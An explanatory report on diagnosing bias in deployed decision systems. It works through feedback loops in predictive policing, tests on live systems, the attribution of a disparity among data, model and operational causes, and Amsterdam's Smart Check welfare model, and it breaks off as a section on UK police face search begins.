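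Warning staff about bias may help, although the evidence is thin. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 non-experts make parole decisions about profiles based on COMPAS records, rebalanced so that each criminal history appeared equally often for each race and sex. Participants decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. They showed less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when deciding alone, but only marginally less than with the recommendations without charts, which were balanced by design. The bias shown in the charts came from a random number generator, so the experiment did not test whether people can correct a biased AI.

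A tool can also make people less biased. In the Colorado trial, which covered 4,681 children over 17 months, Grimon and Mills randomly decided which families' scores the child-protection teams could see. Without the tool, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children at similar risk. With the tool, the two groups were investigated at about the same rate. The total number of investigations did not change. Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

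The racial result is uncertain because only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. The estimated 13-point reduction across all Black children is imprecise. The setting was also unusually favourable, because teams of about five people discussed each case and had information that the model lacked.

In court research more generally, *Man and machine* describes a 2024 review of 21 articles that found little evidence of unequal effects by race or ethnicity, but also few high-quality studies. Because results differ this much, a deployer has to measure what its own staff do rather than assume that human review will correct a biased system or make a fair one worse.

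### How a feedback loop runs away

If police look mainly for drug offences, and seldom for insider trading or wage theft, drug offences will make up most of the crime records. A system trained on those records will then send police to look for more drug offences, as the textbook chapter *Fairness* points out. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out what happens when this cycle repeats.

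Their model has one police officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one coloured ball for each crime on record, red for area A and black for area B. Each day:

1. Somebody draws a ball at random, and the officer patrols the area of that colour. An area with 60% of the recorded crime therefore has a 60% chance of a patrol.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
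3. The ball goes back into the urn. If the officer discovered a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it.

The area without a patrol never adds a ball, however much crime there is.

Suppose first that the true crime rates are equal. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting records and on luck, so the system never detects that the rates are the same. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

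If the rates differ even slightly, the result is worse. Let area A's rate be 10% and area B's 11%. Patrols in proportion to crime would send the officer to area B 52.4% of the time. But if s is area B's current share of the balls, its expected share of the new ones is:

0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s))

When s is 50%, this gives 52.4%, the right answer. It gives 62.3% when s is 60%, and 90.8% when s is 90%. New records are always more skewed towards area B than the existing ones, so area B's share tends to keep rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all patrols go to area B.

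They then ran the model with figures for Oakland, California, using past police records as the starting balls and estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. Allocating police in proportion to drug use would have put 56.7% of them in the area with the most records and the rest in the area with the second most. In the simulation, all of them ended up in the first area. Including crimes reported by residents, which come in whether or not there is a patrol, reduced the error but did not remove it. These simulations show how a loop could develop, but not how far it went in any real city.

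The correction is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If the officer goes to an area 90% of the time, the system ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there, and if the officer goes to the other area 10% of the time, it ignores 10% of the crimes discovered there. With s as area B's share of patrols, the chances of adding a ball are now:

- area A: (1 − s) × 0.10 × s
- area B: s × 0.11 × (1 − s)

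Both contain the factor s(1 − s), which cancels, so new balls arrive in the ratio 10 to 11 whatever the current records are. The urn then settles at the true ratio. Weighting each record less as patrols increase would have the same effect without discarding data. The same method corrected the insurer's fraud totals by dividing recorded frauds by the investigation rate.

Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing system, by filtering the records that went into it. The predictions then fluctuated noisily around the right ratio. This correction doesn't require access to a system's internal workings, so a deployer could make it without the provider.

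The correction works only if officers discover crime in proportion to its true rate wherever they patrol. Suppose both areas have a true rate of 10%, but officers in area B stop more people and record a crime on 20% of their visits. The corrected system will end up sending two-thirds of patrols to area B, because it adjusts for how often police go there but not for how they behave. The method also requires an accurate record of patrols, and some patrols in every area. For crimes that residents report, it works only if people in both areas report them in proportion to the true rates. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution might fail when these proportions don't hold.

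A system's outputs can also change who uses it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models that affect what they predict, describes experiments in which deploying a model changes two groups' shares of the user base but nothing else about the users. If a speech-recognition service works badly for people with one accent, they may stop using it. The next version then has fewer recordings of them to learn from, while average accuracy among the remaining users goes up.

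### Tests on a live system

**Replaying logged inputs** shows whether the system or its cases changed. The investigator takes the insurer's recent claims, exactly as the system received them, and runs them through the launch version with its original settings. Suppose the gap in flag rates between groups was 2 points at launch and is 9 points now. If the replay also gives 9 points, the claims must have changed, and that change is enough to explain the increase without the new software or settings. If the replay gives 2 points, the launch version would still produce about the same gap as before, so the investigator should examine later changes to the system. A result in between suggests that both contributed, but calculating their shares takes further steps.

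The test works only if the insurer has kept the old model, its thresholds and the original inputs, including any that staff later corrected. Even then, a replay can't show what staff would have done with the old flags.

Before launch, the insurer can use a similar calculation to predict the effects of some changes. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) simulates a new population by weighting each test case by its group's expected share of the population divided by that group's share of the test data. The insurer could do the same with types of claim. If phone claims make up 20% of group B's honest claims in the test data but will soon make up 60%, each phone claim gets a weight of 3 and each online claim a weight of 0.5. If the system wrongly flags 10% of the phone claims and 5% of the online ones, group B's false positive rate will rise from 6% to 8%.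 This assumes that the new phone claims will resemble the old ones.

**Running old and new settings side by side** tests a change before it affects anybody. The system applies both thresholds to every claim, but staff see only the flags from the old one. If the new threshold would flag an extra 300 of 10,000 honest claims in group A and an extra 900 of 10,000 in group B, the change would add 6 percentage points to the gap. Because both thresholds use the same claims, month-to-month differences in customers can't affect the comparison.

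A silent test does not measure how staff react to the output. To measure that, the deployer has to show the new output for some cases and withhold it for others at random, as in the Colorado trial. Grimon and Mills assigned whole households, and a family that was reported again stayed in the same half of the trial. Otherwise, each new report would have given a family another chance of having a visible score, making the two halves harder to compare.

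**Comparing override rates by group** tests for uneven reliance, but the comparison should be between flags with similar scores. In this hypothetical example, staff review 1,000 flags from each group:

| | Group A: flags | Group A: dismissed | Group B: flags | Group B: dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 500 | 300 (60%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |
| Far above the threshold | 500 | 50 (10%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
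| All flags | 1,000 | 350 (35%) | 1,000 | 340 (34%) |

Staff dismiss flags at almost the same overall rate for groups A and B, but they dismiss weak flags much more often for group A. The overall rates don't show this difference because group B has more weak flags, which staff are generally more likely to dismiss.

A difference of this kind is a reason to look further. Staff may have seen evidence that the model lacked, so the investigator should have a sample of both upheld and dismissed flags relabeled blind. The investigator should also examine cases that staff pursued without a flag from the system. Splitting the results by reviewer shows whether the pattern comes from a few people or from the guidance everyone follows. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues that agencies fighting fraud need pilots and audits of this sort, which examine how people use a tool as well as how accurate the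 model is.

**Keeping a random sample outside the system's influence** is the best protection against feedback. The insurer could choose 1% of all claims at random and investigate them whatever their scores, using investigators who can't see the scores. In Ensign and colleagues' model, an officer who chose an area at random every day would learn that two equal areas were equal. A one-off audit isn't enough, because every round of retraining can restart the loop.

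If the fraud rate in group B's ordinary files rises every year while the group's rate in the random sample stays level, the insurer's choice of which claims to investigate is probably causing the increase. The random sample also provides the true outcomes needed to compare error rates in the replay and side-by-side tests. The sample works only if investigators treat both groups alike, and for a small group it may take years to become large enough.

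A deployer that runs these checks every month needs a rule for when to act, since gaps move up and down by chance. *KAISEN* applies CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from industrial quality control, to gaps in error rates. Each month, the deployer subtracts the usual gap and a small allowance from the current gap and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero whenever it would become negative. Suppose the usual gap is 4 points, the allowance is 1 point and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 8. If the total starts at zero and the gap grows to 7 points and stays there, the total rises by 2 a month and the alarm sounds in the fourth month. A lower alarm level would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms, so *KAISEN* reports the detection delay and the average time between false alarms. *KAISEN* describes its use of the method as a first probe, well short of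 a validated tool for hospitals.

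## Dividing a disparity among the layers, and when it cannot be done

Tests on the data, the model and the live system may show that a gap has several causes. An organisation deciding where to spend money will then want to know how many points of the gap each cause accounts for. Dividing a gap among its causes is called attribution. In a small example it takes only simple arithmetic, but even there it has more than one correct answer.

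### A gap that grew after launch

Suppose the insurer's model makes errors on 10% of group A's claims, both in development and in use. Group B's claims are either easy or hard for the model. After launch, hard claims became more common in group B, and the insurer introduced a new claim form that left out a question which had helped the model with hard claims.

| Group B | In development | In use |
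|---|---|---|
| Easy claims (share of total) | 80% | 50% |
| Hard claims (share of total) | 20% | 50% |
| Error on easy claims | 10% | 10% |
| Error on hard claims | 30% | 34% |
| Overall error | 14% | 22% |
| Gap with group A | 4 points | 12 points |

Four of the 12 points were already there in development, so they come from the data or the model, and learning curves and similar checks can divide them further. To divide the other 8, the auditor works out what group B's error would have been if only one thing had changed:

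- New mix, old form: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%
- Old mix, new form: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 34% = 14.8%

If the auditor changes the mix first, the error rises from 14% to 20%, and the new form then raises it to 22%. This order attributes 6 points to the mix and 2 to the form. If the auditor changes the form first, the form adds only 0.8 points and the mix adds 7.2. The results differ by 1.2 points because the new form raises the error rate on hard claims by 4 points, and the new mix makes an additional 30% of all claims hard (0.04 × 0.30). Those 1.2 points arise only when both changes are made.

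The usual compromise is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It averages over every possible order:

share of a cause = average of (error after adding the cause − error just before adding it)

The mix gets (6 + 7.2)/2, or 6.6 points, and the form gets (2 + 0.8)/2, or 1.4. The shares always add up to the total, and a change that makes no difference in any order gets zero. But splitting the 1.2 points equally is a convention that no measurement could show to be right. Averaging over every order also becomes laborious, since three causes have 6 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. With many causes, researchers estimate the average from a sample of orders.

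Group A's error didn't change here, which keeps the example short. If it had, the auditor would divide each group's change separately and subtract.

### Finding out which parts changed

In real systems, the auditor has to find out what changed. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, by Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), describes how to do this. They trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs taken for an American remote-dermatology service, and counted it as correct if the right condition was among its top three guesses. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 points on that service's cases, and by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

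The researchers drew a causal diagram in which age and sex affect which condition a person has, and all three affect the photographs. They then compared the two countries one step at a time, reweighting the cases so that everything earlier in the diagram matched. The countries differed at every step. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common among people of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed even for similar patients with the same condition. In one group of older women, for example, the typical case had five photographs instead of three.

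Their other experiment shows why this matters for repairs. They trained a model on patients in general intensive-care units to predict who would stay more than three days, and tested it on patients in cardiac units. In both places its accuracy varied by about 7 points between age groups. The researchers then adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates across ages in the general units. This cut the accuracy gap to 0.8 points in those units but increased it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units. People aged 45 to 64 had been worse off than other ages in the general units but better off in the cardiac ones, so it is not surprising that a correction designed for the general units widened the gap in the cardiac units.

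These tests identify what changed, but not how many points each change contributes. They depend on a diagram that the researchers drew themselves, and they can miss a real change when the sample is small. They also can't test anything missing from the records. In the intensive-care data, that included the reason for admission, which Schrouff and colleagues consider a main driver of all the other variables.

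Whether there is a disparity to divide also depends on the fairness measure. According to *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, a change in the outcome rate alone can upset demographic parity but not equalized odds. In the earlier example of falling fraud in group B, the share of claims the system flagged fell from 30% to about 26%, although its error rates stayed the same. An auditor would therefore find a change when comparing selection rates but not when comparing false positive rates.

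An average loss of accuracy can hide a larger loss in one group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, first test whether any group above a minimum size has lost more accuracy than a chosen tolerance, then look for a few variables that could account for the loss. They took a model that predicts readmissions and moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves a different population. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the patients.

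The number of emergency visits explained the loss better than any other variable, and the two hospitals extracted that number from their records differently. Once the researchers corrected the extraction, the differences between the hospitals' patients no longer caused a significant drop in any group. An operational fault had looked like a change in the patients, and correcting it required no new training data or new model.

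The method lists a variable as a possible explanation if the test fails to rule it out, so a small dataset leaves more variables on the list. Singh and colleagues therefore expect a human expert to check which one is the true cause.

### Measuring how much each change contributed

To separate a change in the mix from a change in the errors, an auditor has to compare the same kinds of case before and after. Some kinds may be common at only one of those times. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, make the comparison on a "shared" population, in which most of the weight goes to cases that are common in both datasets. If p is the share of one kind of case before and q is its share after, its weight is proportional to:

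pq/(p + q)

Dozens of features produce too many kinds of case to count, so the researchers train a second model to predict which dataset each case came from. They give the most weight to cases whose dataset the model can't predict.

In the insurer's example, the formula gives a shared population in which 31.7% of claims are hard. Group B's error rises from 14% to 16.3% with the shared mix, to 17.6% when the new form is added, and to 22% when the new mix replaces the shared one. This attributes 1.3 points to the form and 6.7 to the mix. There are now four divisions of the same 8 points. Each calculates the form's part by multiplying the 4-point increase in errors on hard claims by a different share of hard claims: 20%, 31.7%, 35% or 50%.

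Cai and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicted who had a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% in Maryland. About three-quarters of the drop came from a difference in how people's recorded characteristics related to employment, and the rest from a different mix of people. The researchers had withheld education from the model, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. A new model trained on West Virginia data that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland. The problem appeared only when the model was used in another state, but the right place to fix it was in development, so knowing when a gap appeared isn't enough to decide which layer has to change.

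The method can also help in choosing between repairs. In one experiment, the training data included only people aged 25 or under, and almost all of the loss came from people unlike any in the training data, so the repair required new records. In another, young people were merely over-represented, and reweighting the existing records raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%.

The method splits the loss from a changed mix into two parts, and Cai and colleagues admit that the split can be arbitrary. Because the method works on average error, an auditor can apply it to one group at a time, but not directly to the error of whichever group is worst off. It fails altogether if the two datasets have no cases in common. If group B had made no hard claims in development, nobody would know how often the original model got them wrong, so nobody could say how much of the later error was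 due to the form.

Economists have divided pay gaps between groups in a similar way since the 1970s. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) build on that work in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, dividing the change in accuracy at two levels. They first replace the old data with the new in a fixed order: basic facts such as age and sex, then the other features, then the relationship between all of these and the outcome. Within the last two steps, they use Shapley values to rank individual variables by how well each explains where accuracy changed. The method doesn't need a full causal diagram, but someone has to decide which facts are basic, and the first-level shares depend on the order of replacement.

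When a readmission model trained on a hospital's general patients was applied to its patients with heart failure, accuracy fell from 70% to 53%. Most of the loss came from differences between the two groups of patients. Two diagnoses contributed most, one for drug-related or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance-use disorders in remission. This made sense to the hospital's clinicians, because more than 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. Comparing averages would have been little help, since nearly every variable differed significantly between the groups.

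In another test, a model that predicted who had public health insurance was 84% accurate in Nebraska and 66% accurate in Louisiana. The gap arose mainly because the model's inputs related differently to having public insurance in the two states. Annual income contributed most, perhaps because the cost of living differs between them.

Feng and colleagues point out that the same statistical result can require different repairs. Retraining may help if a diagnosis is more common because the patients really are different. If it is more common because staff record it differently, the hospital should change how they record it.

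### When the figures cannot settle the cause

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley averaging throughout, and shows that the same loss of accuracy can have different attributions depending on which way causation runs. Suppose a model predicts how severe an illness is from the level of a substance in the blood, and both have risen. If the illness produces the substance, the model's extra errors are attributed to the rise in severity. If the substance causes the illness, they are attributed to the rise in the substance. The paper constructs a pair of cases like this in which the error increases by exactly the same amount. In general, observational data can't show which way causation runs, so someone who knows the subject has to specify it.

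Their method therefore needs a causal diagram and data on every variable in it. It also assumes that the parts of the system can change independently. In the insurer's case, the new form may have turned some easy claims into hard ones. If so, the calculation that combines the new form with the old mix of claims describes a situation that could never have occurred. A wrong diagram can still give shares that add up to the right total, so a correct total doesn't show that the diagram is right.

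The researchers tested the method on a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from Midwestern hospitals, after removing some of the older ones, and then used it on patients from Southern hospitals. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in prediction error to the difference in age. The researchers knew they had created an age difference, but they did not know how the remaining 70% or so should have been divided.

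Two newer methods divide something other than error. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides a change in a model's average prediction, such as a bank's loan approval rate, among changes in the make-up of the applicants. One factor might be the share of applicants who have jobs, and another the share of employed applicants who earn less than $50,000. The calculation doesn't need true outcomes, so a bank could use it before anyone has had time to repay or default, but it can't show whether the new decisions are more or less accurate.

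Bewley and colleagues also report how much of the change their method leaves unexplained. In a test on breast cancer data, the model combined 100 decision trees, each of which divided the patients in its own way. The unexplained share ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%, depending on the tree. The method picks the tree that leaves the least unexplained, but another tree might explain almost as much using different groups of patients.

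*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) compares a disparity in the real world with the one in a generative model, a system that produces text or images. The method divides the difference between the two by causal route. An income gap between men and women might be direct, run through an intermediate factor such as occupation, or reflect a third factor associated with both sex and income. The method also replaces the world's causal relationships with the model's in three steps, in a fixed order that starts with the outcome. The three routes and three steps give nine terms. Six of these are zero for an ordinary prediction model, which takes everything except the outcome from real records.

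All the methods that use errors also require reliable recorded outcomes. If the insurer has started to investigate more of group B's hard claims, it will discover more of the model's mistakes there, and better detection will appear in the attribution as worse performance.

### Objections to the three layers

Feedback can turn operational bias into data bias. Suppose the claims department's low threshold for phone claims leads to extra investigations, and a year later the developers retrain the model on the results. Restoring the threshold would have removed the gap before the retraining, but it won't afterwards, because the skewed files have affected the new model. Barr and colleagues contrast the closed loop in the research literature, where bias can start at any point and travel round, with the ISO/IEC scheme, in which influence runs one way. If a loop has been running for years, there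 may be no useful answer to where the bias began, but the insurer can still find out what would remove the gap in any given version of the system.

Some disparities arise only when two layers are at fault together. Barr and colleagues say that algorithm bias, where a model fits typical people best, occurs when the sample is unrepresentative and the model does nothing to compensate. Suppose a group has few records and the training method favours large groups, and together these produce a gap of 5 points. Either more records or a different method would close the gap completely. The Shapley value assigns 2.5 points to each cause, so a manager could easily conclude, wrongly, that both repairs are necessary.

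Other causes, including proxy targets, thresholds and unrepresentative test data, can go in more than one layer. The research literature counts unrepresentative test data as algorithm bias because test data influence development, while ISO/IEC counts it as data bias because the fault is in the data. Maghool and Ceravolo list biased threshold-setting under human subjectivity, regardless of who sets the threshold. An auditor can therefore change the total for each layer by reclassifying one cause, even if the system stays the same. Totals by layer are of little use unless the auditor also publishes the individual causes and how each was classified.

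The most serious objection is that the decision to build a system comes before all three layers. Suppose the insurer's fraud model wrongly flags 10% of the honest customers it checks in each group, but the insurer uses it only on its cheapest policy, which covers 20% of group A and 80% of group B. If honest customers choose policies in the same proportions as everyone else, the model wrongly flags 2% of all honest customers in group A and 8% in group B. This could happen even if the records, the model and the threshold were all faultless. Pfohl and colleagues make the general point that fairness depends on how the decision policy that uses a model affects people, so it is not an inherent property of the model. Schrouff and colleagues begin their list of possible remedies with the selection of the problem, and suggest considering tasks where unfairness would do less harm.

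It is better to ask whether to screen customers at all as a separate question, before measuring anything. Broadening the term "operational bias" to include the choice of policy would conceal that question.

The other objections are fatal only if the layers must be independent causes whose shares add up to the whole, and they don't have to be for choosing tests and repairs. An investigator can look for data bias in the records, model bias in the developers' choices, and operational bias in the logs and settings. A fault that involves two layers will usually leave evidence in both. Maghool and Ceravolo similarly use bias to diagnose weaknesses in a design. They add that classifying bias by source isn't enough to choose an intervention, and they link each type to the stage where it emerges, its technical cause and a way of checking for it.

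For choosing a repair, the insurer should estimate what each one would do to the current gap. Suppose it could put the missing question back on the form, or retrain the model so that errors on group B's hard claims fall by 20 percentage points, without affecting anything else:

| Repair | Error on hard claims | Group B's overall error | Gap with group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 22% | 12 points |
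| Restore the question | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Retrain the model | 14% | 12% | 2 points |
| Both | 10% | 10% | None |

Only 4 of the 12 points date from development, but a better model would remove 10. The other 6 of those 10 appeared after launch, when hard claims became more common, which widened the gap only because the model was already bad at them. An insurer that treated the 8 later points as purely operational might restore the question and remove only 2 of them.

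In the intensive-care experiment, too, the share of the loss attributed to a cause differed from the reduction achieved by addressing it. Zhang and colleagues had attributed 29.5% of the lost performance to age, but when they added older patients to the training data, the loss shrank by 36.6%.

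## Two diagnoses: welfare screening in Amsterdam and police face search in the UK

The auditor in the insurer examples usually had the figures the calculation needed, but with real systems some are missing, which limits what can be diagnosed. Amsterdam disclosed a great deal about Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications, but nobody has explained why the model's bias changed direction. British police search custody photographs with a commercial algorithm whose training data are not public, yet laboratory tests and a brief change of policy show fairly clearly what its threshold does.

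### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, call applicants in and visit their homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigated cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

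The technical details come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, one of the news organisations that investigated the system. The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The developers left out gender, age and nationality, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that makes it relatively easy to see how each feature affects the score.

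The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned only from people whom somebody had already chosen to investigate. This is the selective labels problem. More than half of these cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7% of people.

The label was also vague, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser for the city, gave the journalists figures showing that more than half of the investigations of applications found no evidence of wrongdoing. Yet more than half of the cases in the training set were labelled "worthy". The two figures may cover different cases, but they suggest that the label meant something broader than proven wrongdoing.

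### The first model's errors

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model was much more likely to flag those who were not Dutch, although its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistaken. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

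The city judged fairness by the last row of the table, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate measured efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because it requires a verdict only on the flagged applications. Calculating the false positive rate requires finding out how many of the unflagged applicants had done nothing wrong as well.

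The false positive share makes the disparity look smaller, though. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% worse off by that measure and 70% worse off by the false positive rate. The share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group who had done nothing wrong, and that proportion was lower among non-Dutch applicants.

These proportions follow from the published rates. Dividing 13.70% by 25.86% gives 53%, so the other 47% of Dutch applicants in the data were worth investigating. The same calculation gives 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Both figures are close to the proportion in the training data and far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged in practice, which suggests that they describe people already selected for investigation. They may be a poor guide to how the model would treat all applicants.

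The difference between the recorded 47% and 60% is enough to produce almost the whole gap in false positive rates. The model found 44% of the problem cases among Dutch applicants and 59% among non-Dutch ones. If both groups had the Dutch rates of false discoveries and missed cases, the formula that links these rates would still give a false positive rate of about 43% for non-Dutch applicants, close to the actual 44%. This is only arithmetic, and another model could have made different errors on the same people, but the diagnosis still depends heavily on whether the recorded 47% and 60% were right.

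### Why the labels may have differed

The recorded difference could be real, or investigators may have judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that historical data would carry historical biases into the model.

A less obvious possibility is that bias against Dutch applicants skewed the files. The city tested its caseworkers and found they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, the opposite of the model's pattern. Suppose Dutch and non-Dutch people each submit 1,000 applications, and caseworkers send investigators 60 applications with real problems from each group, plus 70 sound ones from Dutch people and 40 from non-Dutch people. Investigators will then find problems in 46% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch ones, although the groups are identical. A model trained on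 these files could learn that features common among non-Dutch applicants indicate risk.

The invented figures were chosen to match the real ones closely, so the match is not evidence that this happened. The city would need a random audit sample and blind review to find out whether the groups really differed.

The developers' choices may also have contributed. They chose to predict a loosely defined label, and some of the 15 features may have acted as proxies for nationality. Removing suspect features one at a time and retraining the model would test whether they did.

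### Reweighting the training data

The city responded by reweighting the data. Among cases labelled worth investigating, the developers gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among the other cases.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the data contain 100 people from each group, and that 40 of the Western group and 60 of the non-Western group are labeled "worthy". Each worthy Western case gets a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and each worthy non-Western case gets 50/60, or 0.83. The remaining Western cases get a weight of 0.83, and the remaining non-Western cases get 1.25. Both groups now have a weighted rate of 50%, so the model is less likely to learn to treat features correlated with nationality as signs of risk.

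The correction worked on the data the city already had. False positive shares became almost equal between Western and non-Western applicants, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the new model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as expected mathematically when groups have different recorded rates. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and this gap, which the city had not tested for, also grew.

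The improvement is weak evidence about the original cause, because reweighting weakens the link between nationality and the label whether that link comes from prejudiced labels, uneven selection or a real difference. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes.

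### The bias reverses in the pilot

The city then piloted the reweighted model on live applications for a few months in 2023. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for the model in the Dutch government's algorithm register, gives April to July.) The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than the old process had and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation.

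The bias had reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project.

Several explanations are possible, and each has its own test:

| Possible cause | Layer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | None | Calculate margins of error, or run a longer pilot |
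| Reweighting that overcorrected | Model | Run the first model on the pilot's applications |
| A different mix of applicants | Operational | Weight the pilot's applications to match the earlier mix |
| Different standards among the staff who checked the flags | Operational | Have the same staff recheck a sample from both periods blind |
| A threshold that was too low | Model or operational | Recalculate each group's rates at higher thresholds |

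The gap between men and women could plausibly be due to chance, since it comes from only a few months of applications. If half of the applications came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%. That gap of 2.2 percentage points is smaller than its margin of error of about 3 points. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points, slightly more than its margin of about 4.

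The reweighting may have overcorrected. The developers chose the weights to suit past investigations, and nationality may have been less closely linked to problems among ordinary applicants. Running the first model on the pilot's applications would help to test this. If it still wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants, the reweighting probably caused the reversal. If it wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants instead, the applicants or the staff's standards had probably changed. Staff would also have to check the applications that only the first model flagged.

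Investigators also checked flags under different conditions in the pilot, when their verdicts affected applicants. Their earlier verdicts, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 that the first model had flagged, had no consequences for the applicants. The reweighted model and the caseworkers both seemed biased against women and Dutch nationals, possibly because investigators cleared people in those groups more readily. That would make flags on those groups look mistaken more often, whether they came from the model or a caseworker. Blind rechecking would also test this.

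Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, given the large number of wrong flags. The training data make this plausible. If half of the training cases but only 7% of live applications were worth investigating, and nothing else differed, the odds behind a score of 0.56 would be:

0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096

That is a real probability of about 9%. The threshold would have to be about 0.94 for a flag to indicate a 56% chance of a problem. The investigated cases surely differed from ordinary applications in other ways, so these figures show only how large the error could be.

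Lighthouse Reports considers the reversal harder to explain than the excess of flags, but a low threshold can reverse the city's own measure. If the model flagged everybody, each group's false positive share would equal the proportion of its members who had done nothing wrong. In the first model's data, that would be 53% for Dutch and 40% for non-Dutch applicants, so the Dutch would look worse off. The effect would be weaker in live use if few applicants in either group had problems, but the city could have used the stored scores to check for it in an afternoon.

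### What the disclosed data can settle

European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the city ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned totals of correct and incorrect flags. These totals covered the training and test data, the pre-pilot and the pilot, and the model before and after reweighting, which is far more information than most outside investigators get.

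Totals for one characteristic at a time can't show how the model treated migrant women, or whether applicants with similar features got similar results in both periods. The city also couldn't reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they led to the same conclusions. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

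The pilot also lacked a comparison with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced their screening, but the Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications. According to the city's register entry, staff could still refer an unflagged application to investigators, but nobody checked all the unflagged applications to the same standard. The pilot is therefore better evidence about wrong flags than about missed cases.

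### How police search for a face

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. An officer can submit a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a phone, and the software returns a list of similar faces. A trained operator compares the pictures, and an investigating officer is then supposed to look for other evidence before acting. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month. Cognitec, a commercial supplier, provides the algorithm, and police have used the current version since 2021.

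The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this algorithm for the Home Office. The laboratory had photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images, in which Asian, Black and white men and women each made up a sixth.

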